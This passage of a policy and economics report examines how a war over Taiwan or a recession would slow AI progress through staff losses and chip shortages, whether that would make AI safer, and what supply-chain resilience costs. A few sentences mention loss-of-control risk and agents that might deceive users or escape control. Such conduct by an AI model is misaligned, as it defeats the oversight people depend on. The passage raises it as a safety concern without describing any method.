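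### Which remedies work for whom?

The times in the table are rough judgments.

| Remedy | Who it helps most | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast visas | Employers of AI researchers | Weeks, if the rules already exist | The home country may not let people leave |
| Exemption from service | Chip factories | Days, if agreed beforehand | Other families may resent it |
| Retention pay | Companies whose rivals are hiring | Immediate | Does little against danger or call-up |
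| Documented know-how | Replacement engineers who know the trade | Months to years | Misses unwritten skill and is easier to steal |
| Training at a second site | Chipmakers | Years | Needs spare machines as well as staff |

Exempting chip workers from military service looks like Taiwan's best option, because it would keep many employees at work while giving up few soldiers. If 40,000 of TSMC's employees are men aged 20 to 39, a call-up that took 9% of them would remove about 3,600 people from the company but supply only 1.4% of the 260,000 reservists. Ukraine lets employers that it classes as critical protect up to half of their eligible staff from mobilization. Taiwan already lets some graduates do research at a company instead of military service, and TSMC has recruited students graduating in 2026 through that program (TSMC, 2025). But the program is not a full exemption, because the government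 can still summon participants for support duties in wartime.

The United States could expand the O-1 visa route for AI researchers. The visa is for people with extraordinary ability and has no annual limit, and an employer can pay for a decision within 15 working days. Leading researchers often qualify, but many good engineers would not.

Retention pay works best in a recession, when rivals are trying to hire the most valuable people and nobody is in physical danger, but it has limits even then. Wei-Jen Lo left TSMC in July 2025 after 21 years and soon joined Intel. The New York Times' *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets* (2025) describes the government's response. Taiwan's concern about losing knowledge in peacetime could make it reluctant to have engineers write down everything they know or train too many foreigners.

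Training at a second site has the best track record. Templeman and Mastro recount that Taiwan's chip industry began this way. A government research institute sent about forty engineers to the American company RCA, and they returned to set up the island's first chip factory, which opened in 1977. Today's processes are far more complicated and would require training many more people. But those engineers learned by working in a running factory, and the same approach could give a foreign factory second and third experts on each machine, whom it would need if Taiwan's engineers could not travel.

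### Can AI replace the researchers who leave?

OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, already do part of its researchers' work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) gives the figure as 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August and notes that the tasks are well defined. This figure measures the volume of work, so it does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

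OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

Suppose a project consists of 100 such tasks. People had to finish 77 of them in March but only 54 in October, which is 30% fewer. If checking the agents' work took no time, a lab could have lost 30% of its researchers between March and October and still finished as many projects as before. If checking a task completed by an agent took a quarter as long as doing it, the lab could have lost only about 21%. But researchers probably hand over the tasks that suit agents best, and a rival that kept all its people would also have gained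 from the agents.

AI agents cannot fully make up for departures while some of the work still needs a person. If people must do 40% of the work, 1,000 researchers with unlimited agents can do at most as much as 2,500 researchers without agents. If 300 leave, the maximum falls to 1,750, and extra computing power will not raise it. Losing the people who choose which experiments to run would hurt most, although better agents could take over more of that work too.

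Below that maximum, a lab can replace people with compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Gear Live (2026) gives a median of just over $600 a day in mid-August for researchers who used coding agents. Usage therefore seems to be rising fast, though the two figures may cover different groups. At October's rate, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million of AI a year, enough to rent 40,000 H100s at $15,000 each. The agents would need fewer chips, because list prices include OpenAI's profit.

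A lab that loses researchers can partly replace them with AI agents, but running the agents takes compute. In a recession, a well-funded lab could rent the extra chips cheaply. In a war over Taiwan, it would have to take them from its experiments or its paying users. China has fewer chips to spare for agents, so it has a stronger reason to keep its researchers.

Chip factories have much less scope than AI developers to replace staff with AI agents. An agent can search maintenance records and suggest why a machine is producing faulty wafers, and it could help new staff learn faster. But someone still has to open the machine and replace the part, and the agent can't look up fixes that previous engineers never wrote down.

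## How far would AI progress slow, and would that make it safer?

Agents, experiments and training runs all use the same stock of chips, so the slowdown from a crisis depends first on how far that stock falls below its trend. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a war stopped all deliveries and 9% of installed chips failed each year, the stock after two years would be 0.91 × 0.91, or 0.83, of its starting level, a loss of 17%. Had the trend continued, it would have reached 3.3 × 3.3, or 10.9, times its starting level. Developers would therefore have about one-thirteenth of the compute they had expected.

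### The stock after two years without deliveries

The 3.3-fold trend is probably too fast to assume for a crisis that starts now, because it includes a surge in 2023. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

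For each growth rate, the table shows how many times smaller the chip stock would be than expected. "Planned deliveries" are the chips that would have kept the stock on trend.

| Chips that fail each year | Deliveries | Stock after two years (start = 1) | Shortfall on a 3.3-fold trend | Shortfall on a 2.6-fold trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0.90 | 12 times | 7.5 times |
| 9% | None | 0.83 | 13 times | 8.2 times |
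| 20% | None | 0.64 | 17 times | 10.6 times |
| 9% | 10% of those planned | 1.8 or 1.4, depending on the trend | 5.9 times | 4.8 times |

A small flow of new chips helps more than better maintenance does. But the last row is optimistic, because planned deliveries rise steeply and factories outside Taiwan might not be able to expand that quickly. If deliveries stayed at 10% of their rate on the day the war began, they would roughly replace the chips that failed, so the stock would stay level and end up at between one-seventh and one-sixth of the 2.6-fold trend.

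Estimates of the stock of AI chips vary. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Growing 2.6-fold a year, 15 million would have become about 24 million by July. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, which implies a total of 44 million. The 44 million figure is probably too high, because some of those sites were still under construction. Epoch AI's count also includes chips that owners have received but not yet switched on, which would soften the effect of a blockade in the first few months.

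If the stock is 30 million H100-equivalents, a 9% annual failure rate destroys 2.7 million of them a year. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Failures therefore barely matter while deliveries continue.

Chip failures could matter a great deal in a long war. A 9% annual failure rate implies an average life of about 11 years, but Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts only three to six. Both could be right, because owners may normally retire a working chip when a newer one does more with the same power, but would keep it in a shortage. If chips do wear out after about five years, though, the losses would come late and then very quickly, because most of the stock is new. After two years without deliveries, only about 6% of the chips would be more than five years old, rising to 15% after three years,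 38% after four and 100% after five.

The shortfall would also be larger for some uses than others. Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, both of which newer hardware improves. If that growth would otherwise have continued for two years, a blockade would leave about 1/26 of the expected capacity for agents.

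A developer can protect its research for a while by serving fewer users. One that uses half its compute for research could double its research compute if it stopped serving users entirely. But OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, six months of growth would also double research compute, and the developer wouldn't have to give up its customers.

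### Why time horizons follow compute

Having one-eighth of the expected compute does not make models eight times worse. Researchers often relate compute to ability using the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

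Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule: if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The derivation starts with two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on the training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

If a better method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles. In the second equation, developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

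growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that quadruples every year grows twice as fast as one that doubles.

The first equation implies that the time horizon's growth rate equals ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A). The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

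In the second equation, more experiments speed up the growth of A, but each improvement makes the next one harder. The two effects balance when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, it follows that:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. If ε had been changing, steady growth in compute would have made the time horizon's growth speed up or slow down. So ε was constant, and the time horizon's growth rate was proportional to that of compute.

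Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the time horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles about every seven months, as METR observed. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double. A recession that cut compute growth from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year would also roughly double the time horizon's doubling time, because compute grows about as much in two years at 1.6-fold as in one year at 2.6-fold.

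One test of part of the theory used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with similar methods, so comparing models within a family shows the effect of compute alone. A single value of ε explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The support is decent but comes from only two families, and the largest models did slightly worse than a straight-line fit predicts.

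### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On that path, an agent that can complete a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that can do so 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it starts. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away takes 28 months instead of 14, a delay of just over a year. One six doublings away takes 84 months instead of 42, a delay of three and a half years.

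The delays grow if returns to compute are falling, and there are hints of this in the results for the largest models. In a version of the forecast that allows for falling returns, the slowdown means AI reaches 50% success on week-long tasks seven years later, rather than two.

Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. The forecast's dates are a year old and rely on capability data that ends in 2025, so the lengths of the delays it predicts are more useful than the dates.

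The rule works less well for a sudden stop. It predicts that progress would eventually end if compute stopped growing, but in the meantime developers could still run experiments on the chips they had. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1 (an assumption) and experimental compute stays frozen, the second equation implies that algorithms would become 2.3 times better after one year and 3.5 times better after two, instead of 3.5 and about 12 times. AI would therefore keep improving through a two-year blockade, but much more slowly. The time horizon would be about 1.8 times as long after two years, compared with about 11 times on METR's trend.

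All of this assumes that computing power, not research labor, limits how fast algorithms improve. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves while hiring continues at its old pace, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change much more. If better models sped up the research that produces better models, progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers call this a software-only singularity, and Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude it.

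### What a tenfold cut would do

Another model, from 2026, covers a more violent event, in which a developer suddenly loses 90% of the compute it uses for research and training. It builds on a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. Its median result is that progress slows by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

Overall, progress slows less than tenfold because software keeps improving. At first, the cut means the developer can add to its model's training only a tenth as fast, so progress slows tenfold. As its methods improve, each remaining chip contributes more and progress partly recovers. Progress does not recover fully because the developer runs fewer experiments and needs better software than before to reach the same level of ability, so it has to find harder ideas.

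If r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the eventual slowdown N is:

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

With r at 3.5 and β at 1, N is the square root of 35, or about 5.9. The slowdown would range from 3.5-fold if ideas barely got harder to find to nearly the full tenfold if they got harder extremely quickly. The main uncertainty is how fast software is improving now, and some of the evidence on r comes from AI researchers' opinions. The calculation also assumes that a developer can keep training its existing models. If an advance required training a new model from scratch, the slowdown would probably be larger.

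The sixfold figure compares a developer that loses 90% of its compute with one whose compute stays frozen, so the slowdown relative to growing compute would be larger. If, to use invented numbers, an advance takes one year with growing compute and two years with frozen compute, it would take 12 years after a 90% cut, or 12 times as long as with growing compute.

| | Whitfill and colleagues | The tenfold-cut model |
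|---|---|---|
| What changes | How fast compute grows | How much compute a developer has |
| Comparison | Compute keeps growing on trend | Compute stays frozen |
| Result | Half the growth in compute, half the growth in time horizon | About six times slower |
| Closest crisis | A recession that reduces chip orders | Destruction or loss of most data centers |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the models comes from these different questions. Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, a developer that lost 90% of its compute and then returned to 2.6-fold annual growth would be about 2.4 years behind, but it would eventually progress at its old speed. In the tenfold-cut model, compute never grows again, so the slowdown lasts. The models do differ on what happens if compute stops growing. Progress fades toward zero under the Whitfill rule, whereas in the tenfold-cut model AI's own research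 can help keep it going, although experiments still matter most.

A blockade of Taiwan falls between the two cases. Developers would fall far below trend but keep most of their chips, so the effect would resemble the second model's frozen baseline more than its tenfold cut. The sixfold figure would apply only if the war also destroyed data centers or cut off their power.

### Does extra time reduce the danger?

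Slower progress would give researchers more time to study each generation of models before the next arrived, and lawmakers more time to write laws. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow about 11-fold while a legislature spends two years on a law. At half that pace, they grow just over 3-fold, so the law is less likely to be out of date when it takes effect.

But extra time also means more months of exposure to the models already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, distinguishes state hazard, the risk from each month that a model of a given ability exists, from step hazard, the risk from each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it reduces the total risk only if safety researchers use the time to make the models less dangerous.

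Suppose, as an invented example, that a stage of development takes 18 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.5 in total. The cumulative hazard is 0.68, which means a 49% chance of catastrophe. If the same stage takes three times as long and safety doesn't improve, the cumulative hazard rises to 1.04 and the chance to 65%. Safety research would have to remove about a third of that hazard to bring the chance back to 49%. If it removed half, the chance would fall to 41%.

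Gan's own scenario gives a much larger benefit. It starts from an illustrative judgment by the AI Futures Project that there is a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control if development runs at full speed from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts. In the scenario, the developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the original development path. At the lowest research productivity for which the plan's guarantees on monthly risk and delay still hold, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the developer's models over five years.

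That plan relies on continued growth in compute, which a blockade would stop. In the scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If deliveries stop, the developer still needs half its compute after waiting a year, so the delay frees no extra compute for safety. A planned pause while chips keep arriving could therefore be much safer than a blockade that causes the same delay.

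In Gan's model, however, the speed of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount it receives. If a shortage slowed capability research while safety kept its share, researchers would therefore build more protection before each advance. Gan's assumption seems plausible for safety work that mainly needs people and access to existing models, but less so for experiments that need large training runs, because a shortage would slow those too.

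### Secrecy and safety budgets in a crisis

A war might lead governments and AI developers to keep their best models secret, as American physicists began to do with uranium research in 1940. Outside testers and foreign researchers could then no longer find the models' mistakes. Officers who believed the enemy was about to deploy a stronger system would also be reluctant to wait for another month of tests. Commanders might instead demand more testing before relying on a system that could fail in battle, but an army can test whether a model follows orders without learning whether it would be safe in other circumstances.

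A chip shortage could make AI easier to supervise. AI chips are expensive and housed in known buildings, and a developer could not secretly equip a large new data center while no chips were being delivered. A government could use this to monitor its own companies. Enemies would find it much harder to monitor each other, because neither side would let the other's inspectors in during a war.

In a recession, the more immediate threat to safety research is a lack of money. A company running out of cash might lay off researchers whose work does not bring in revenue. But moving their compute to other research would gain the company little. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed uses half its compute for capability research and 5% for safety. If it moved three percentage points from safety to capability, capability research would get 6% more compute. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year,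 new deliveries would add that much in about three weeks.

That makes a large cut to safety compute look unwise in normal times. But in a blockade no new deliveries would come, so even a 6% gain might tempt a developer that feared its rivals. Companies that sell agents to businesses would still have a commercial reason to study why those agents misbehave, but less reason to pay for research on dangers that no customer had yet encountered. A recession would probably reduce that research the most.

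### A narrower American lead

The United States has a large lead in compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A blockade could shrink that lead. Suppose the United States received no new chips for two years and 9% of its stock failed each year, while Chinese factories increased China's stock by 50% a year. The American lead would fall from about sevenfold to less than threefold. Neither side could then be very confident of staying ahead if it slowed down for safety. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader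 stopped.

However, a shortage that slows both countries could lengthen the lead in time. If one country is six months ahead and both then progress at half speed, the other needs a year to reach the leader's current level. The leader could use some of that year for safety. This argument is strong for a global recession that affects both sides, but weak for a war that leaves China's chip factories running.

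Closer parity might also make an agreement on AI easier, since neither country could expect to win a race quickly. But they would still need a way to check compliance, and they seem unlikely to reach an agreement while they are fighting. One is more plausible after a ceasefire, particularly if both countries depend on the same damaged supply chain.

### What happens when chips return?

A slowdown could end in a sudden jump in capabilities. During a chip shortage, researchers would develop methods that they lacked the compute to try at full scale, and new chips would then let many developers try them at once. Abilities that would normally appear over several releases might arrive in one, so safety researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

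After a war over Taiwan, chip production would probably limit the jump. To return to the trend of 2.6-fold annual growth within a year of the end of a two-year blockade, the stock of chips would have to grow about 21-fold in that year. If factories restarted at their prewar rate, the stock would only slightly more than double, growing more slowly than before the war. Chips stranded in Taiwan could add to the initial growth, but would not bring it close to 21-fold.

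A rebound could be sharper after a recession than after a conflict because the chip factories would be intact. If all the hyperscalers cut and then restored their spending as sharply as Google did in 2009 and 2010, chip orders could surge, although the factories would need time to fill them. To preserve any safety benefit, a government would have to prepare before the money returned, for example by requiring developers to complete certain tests before starting a much larger training run.

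The size of the jump may matter less than how much safety research happened before it. In Gan's model, the step hazard depends on how far ability advances, not how quickly. A rapid advance after two productive years of safety research could be less dangerous than a gradual one after two years in which companies dismissed their safety teams.

### Where the models stop

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Without that measurement, it is unclear whether a longer delay would reduce or increase the total danger. The time horizon is no substitute for that measurement, since it tracks how much work an agent can complete, not whether the agent would try to deceive its users or escape their control. A model with a short time horizon can still be dangerous if millions of people use it.

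The slowdown estimates also depend on how far AI agents can replace experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If those agents start to find better algorithms without much additional compute, both models overstate the delay from losing chips. If the agents mostly produce ideas that need large experiments to test, the chip shortage will matter more as untested ideas accumulate. A developer whose compute stayed flat for a year while its agents kept improving would provide much better evidence than either model can.

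Neither slowdown model includes a government that takes over a developer, moves chips to it from other users or orders it to skip tests. Gan represents the rival only as a fixed limit on delay. These omissions matter most in a war, when governments would be most likely to intervene. A mild recession that slowed every country and left safety teams intact could well make AI safer, but a war over Taiwan probably would not, because it would bring the longest delay, the most secrecy and the greatest fear of falling behind.

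## How much resilience is worth paying for, and who will pay?

A country that fears a long chip shortage can pay for protection beforehand. It can store chips, keep spare factories, or support a second source, meaning another supplier or site able to make the same product. Such protection is worth buying if:

chance of a cutoff in a given year × loss the protection would avert > yearly cost

An investment in resilience can avert much less than the total loss. Making processors in America, for example, would avert almost none of the damage from a blockade of Taiwan if the processors still had to go there for packaging.

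### One company's sums and one country's

Industry executives told Mickle that chips made in the United States cost over 25% more than Taiwanese ones. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on chips from Taiwan and earns a gross profit of $30 billion on the products that contain them, the same proportions as in the earlier example of an Nvidia accelerator. If it buys half its chips in the United States at a 25% premium, it pays an extra $1.25 billion a year. If a war then cuts off Taiwan for a year, it keeps $15 billion of gross profit that it would otherwise have lost.

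Suppose ten such companies buy all the Taiwanese chips that Americans use. The 2022 industry report put the American loss from a cutoff at $2.5 trillion, and the table assumes that moving half the chips would avert half that loss.

| | One company | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost each year | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Loss averted in a cutoff | $15 billion | $1,250 billion |
| Value of protection at a 1% yearly chance | $0.15 billion a year | $12.5 billion a year |
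| Value of protection at a 5% yearly chance | $0.75 billion a year | $62.5 billion a year |
| Break-even chance | 8.3% a year | 1% a year |

If the chance of an invasion is 1% a year, the country breaks even by paying for protection, while the company loses more than $1 billion a year by doing so. At 5%, the country gets back five times what it spends, but the company still loses money. Between 1% and 8.3%, protection is worth buying for the country but not for the companies that would have to buy it. Manifold's bettors implied a chance of about 11% a year, at which both should pay.

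A company breaks even on paying more for a resilient chip supply when the chance of a disruption equals the price premium multiplied by its spending on chips, divided by the profit it would lose. For a phone maker that puts a $50 chip in a phone with a gross profit of $400, that chance is about 3%. Companies for which the chip is a minor cost should therefore be quicker to pay the premium.

The rule treats the chance of war as fixed, which may be wrong. Some people think Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield" because a war would hurt everyone who buys the chips, though nobody knows how strong the shield is or whether it exists. If it does, factories elsewhere could weaken it. With a 2% chance of a cutoff and no American factories, the United States would have an expected loss of $50 billion a year. If American factories halved the damage but raised the chance to 3%, the expected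 loss would be $37.5 billion. Adding the $12.5 billion cost of protection brings the total back to $50 billion, so the United States would gain nothing and Taiwan would be in more danger.

### Why companies may pay too little

The ten companies would lose $300 billion of gross profit in a cutoff, about an eighth of the national loss. Most of the rest would fall on businesses and workers who have no contract with a foundry and no say in where it builds. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (2026) calls this gap between the companies' loss and the national loss the resilience externality. A reliable chip factory helps phone buyers and toolmakers as well as its own customers, but it can't charge all of them for that benefit.

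Competition makes it harder for a company to pay for resilience, because rivals can spend the same $1.25 billion a year on lower prices or more research. If the crisis comes, the companies that did not pay will fail together, so none of them will lose customers to the others.

Suppliers have their own reason to underinvest in capacity. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) finds that companies early in a supply chain build too little capacity and pass the cost on to their customers. A memory maker that can meet only 90% of demand but charges 20% more takes in 8% more revenue than it would by meeting all demand at the original price. That extra revenue weakens its incentive to prevent a shortage, even if it doesn't want one.

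Companies may also expect the government to rescue them. The US government saved carmakers and banks in the 2008 financial crisis and airlines in 2020, and its 2025 investment in Intel was arguably another bailout. If the company in the example expected the government to cover half its losses, its break-even chance would double to nearly 17%.

*The Law and Economics of Resilience* draws its best evidence of underinvestment from medicine. Anaïs Galdin studied shortages of generic injectable drugs in the United States from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that manufacturers used unreliable factories because shortages cost them too little. In her model, penalties for shortages raise prices modestly and make shortages much rarer. But nobody has a good estimate of underinvestment across the economy, let alone for AI chips.

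### Why they may pay enough, or too much

A company that still has chips when its rivals have none can charge much more. If the gross profit on each product doubled during the cutoff, the company in the example would earn $30 billion from its American chips instead of $15 billion. Its break-even chance would fall to about 4%, so it would pay for protection without any help if the yearly chance of a cutoff were 5%.

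Part of that gain would be paid by its customers, so it isn't a gain to the country. If several companies compete for the same profits, they could together spend more on protection than it is worth to everyone else. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* suggests this is probably uncommon, because laws against price gouging and fear for their reputations limit what companies can charge in a crisis, and a government may rescue the rivals they hoped to replace.

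*Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) works out when each effect is stronger. In its model, every firm makes a unique product from one custom input. The firm can sign up a supplier at home, one abroad, or both, and it pays a fixed cost for each. The home supplier costs more but is safer. A supplier may fail on its own, or a crisis may stop every supplier in its country. Firms care only about their average profit, not about risk itself.

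The result depends on how customers respond to prices. In the simplest case, they are equally sensitive at every price, and the benefit to customers of one more product exactly cancels the harm to rival firms. A subsidy for having two suppliers still helps, but only because firms with market power charge too much and sell too little. There is no reason to favor suppliers at home.

When customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, as many do, a firm's second supplier does more harm to its rivals. In one version of the model, where other subsidies already correct for monopoly prices, a second supplier that adds $10 million to a firm's expected profit is worth only $5 million to the country, because the rest comes from rivals. The government should then tax firms for having two suppliers. Without those other subsidies, either a tax or a subsidy can be best. In the simulations with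 equal costs and risks in the two countries, the best policy is to discourage second suppliers if a 1% price rise cuts total demand by 1.2%, but to subsidize them if it cuts demand by 1.7%.

The findings on reshoring are less intuitive. If foreign suppliers become riskier, firms switch to home suppliers on their own. Goods are then scarcest when a crisis strikes at home, because few firms have a foreign supplier, so the government may want to encourage buying abroad. If foreign suppliers are instead as safe as home suppliers but much cheaper, too many firms depend on them, and favoring home suppliers makes more sense. Risk abroad alone therefore doesn't justify subsidizing home production, since firms may already have responded to it.

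This model partly fits AI chips, because accelerators are custom products and reworking a design for a second foundry has a large fixed cost. But it assumes a firm can buy as much as it wants from any supplier that is still open, and advanced packaging and memory makers have little spare capacity. Reserving their existing capacity mostly takes chips from another buyer, which is the wasteful kind of protection, whereas paying for new capacity increases the total supply. The model also has no stockpiles, and its customers are households, so a missing chip never stops another factory. Because it leaves out those factories, it probably understates underinvestment in chips.

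*Optimal Resilience in Multi-Tier Supply Chains* models a supply chain with several stages of production. When governments can subsidize resilience but not purchases, the best subsidies are larger for early stages than for late ones, provided that buyers' bargaining power does not increase along the chain. If that condition holds for chips, public money would do more good at toolmakers, packaging plants and memory factories than at Nvidia.

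### How a small shock can stop a long chain

A chain with backups at every stage can still collapse. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model a very large number of small firms. Each needs several custom inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each of them. It can produce only if, for every input, at least one supplier can produce and the link to that supplier works. If a share r of the suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is:

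(1 − (1 − x × r)^n)^m

Here x is the chance that a link works, n is the number of possible suppliers of each input, and m is the number of inputs.

Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If each link to a supplier works 90% of the time, about 97% of firms can produce, however long the chain. If each link works 80% of the time, 74% of firms can produce after five stages, 42% after ten, and about 1% after fourteen. In a very long chain, the share of firms that can produce drops from nearly four-fifths to almost zero when the reliability of the links falls below about 84%.

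Firms in the model can pay to make their supply links more reliable. They spend less on this when their suppliers are already dependable, because they need only one working link per input. For a range of costs and profits, this leaves the network at the edge of collapse. A planner who counted everyone's losses would never leave it there, because a little more spending near the edge prevents an enormous loss. The planner would either spend enough to move the network clear of the edge or, if that cost too much, not try. A single fragile product also makes every product that depends on it fragile.

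The collapse happens only if products need several custom inputs. If firms could buy every input from any working supplier, output would fall gradually. But custom inputs are common in electronics. When a fire stopped a Philips chip plant in March 2000, Ericsson could not get the parts for its phones. It lost an estimated several hundred million dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

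The model's most important assumption does not fit TSMC or ASML. In the model, no firm is big enough to matter alone, and every input has at least two suppliers. A blockade that stopped TSMC would stop accelerator production directly, so explaining the stoppage does not require a theory of fragile networks. The model fits much better for the thousands of smaller companies that supply ASML and the chemical makers. It may therefore be more useful for a recession than for a war. Elliott and colleagues give tighter credit as an example of a shock that makes every link slightly less reliable. A supply chain that had survived single bankruptcies might not survive such a shock.

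### Why a cheap part can cause a large loss

Economists use Hulten's theorem as a standard shortcut for estimating how a shock to one industry affects the whole economy. They multiply the size of the shock by the industry's sales as a share of total output. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) point out that, by this method, a shock to Walmart does as much damage as a proportionally equal shock to electricity production, since each had sales of about 4% of American output.

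The shortcut works for small shocks. In a large one, people who can't do without a product bid up its price, so its share of spending rises. Baqaee explains in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) that electricity's share would soar after a bad shock, while Walmart's would fall as shoppers went elsewhere. A better estimate uses the average of the shares before and after:

loss ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × size of the shock

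In the 1970s, crude oil's share of world output rose from 1.8% to 7.6%, while production fell 13% below its trend. The shortcut of multiplying that shortfall by oil's initial share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced chips account for 0.2% of world output and a blockade removes 60% of them. The formula measures changes in logarithms, so the shock counts as 92%, and the shortcut gives a loss of just under 0.2% of output. If buyers bid up prices until chips made up 2% of output, the loss would be about 1%. Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a blockade is far higher, at 5.3%, but it also includes lost trade and financial panic.

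Baqaee and Farhi assume competitive markets without market failures, so their formula can't show whether companies protect themselves enough. Using it also requires knowing the share after the shock, which nobody knows in advance. But two of their conditions for a large loss fit AI chips well, because customers have no good substitute and workers from other industries can't quickly start making the product. Losing one supplier among many is much less serious because its customers switch, but TSMC is close to being a whole industry for frontier AI.

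If the remaining chips went to the most valuable uses, protecting the first half of the supply would avert more than half the loss, and the country's break-even chance in the example would be below 1%.

### What stored chips, spare factories and second sources cost

AI chips lose value quickly in storage. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on them has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, buying the same computing power new would cost 67% of the original price after one year and 45% after two. Including 5% interest on the money tied up, storing chips costs about 38% of their value in the first year. Using the oldest chips first and replacing them with new ones doesn't avoid this cost, because every chip then goes into service late.

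The table compares ways the example company could protect half of its $10 billion yearly supply. It assumes that keeping an idle production line ready costs 40% of the value of the chips the line could make.

| Protection | Yearly cost | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of stored chips | $0.5 billion | Three months | Too short for a long blockade |
| A year of stored chips | $1.9 billion | One year | The chips are out of date when needed |
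| Second source in regular use | $1.25 billion | As long as its own supplies do | May use an older process |
| Idle production line | $2 billion | As long as its own supplies do | Poor yield until the staff have practiced |

On these numbers, storage is cheaper than a second source for cutoffs of up to about eight months, which helps explain why companies hold some stock without being paid to. Grossman and colleagues cite a McKinsey finding that a company faces a disruption of one to two months every 3.7 years on average. If such a disruption stopped all deliveries for two months, stored chips covering half the supply would save the company $2.5 billion, or nearly $0.7 billion a year averaged over 3.7 years. Holding that stock costs about $0.3 billion a year, so the company could sensibly pay for it and still refuse to store enough for a war.

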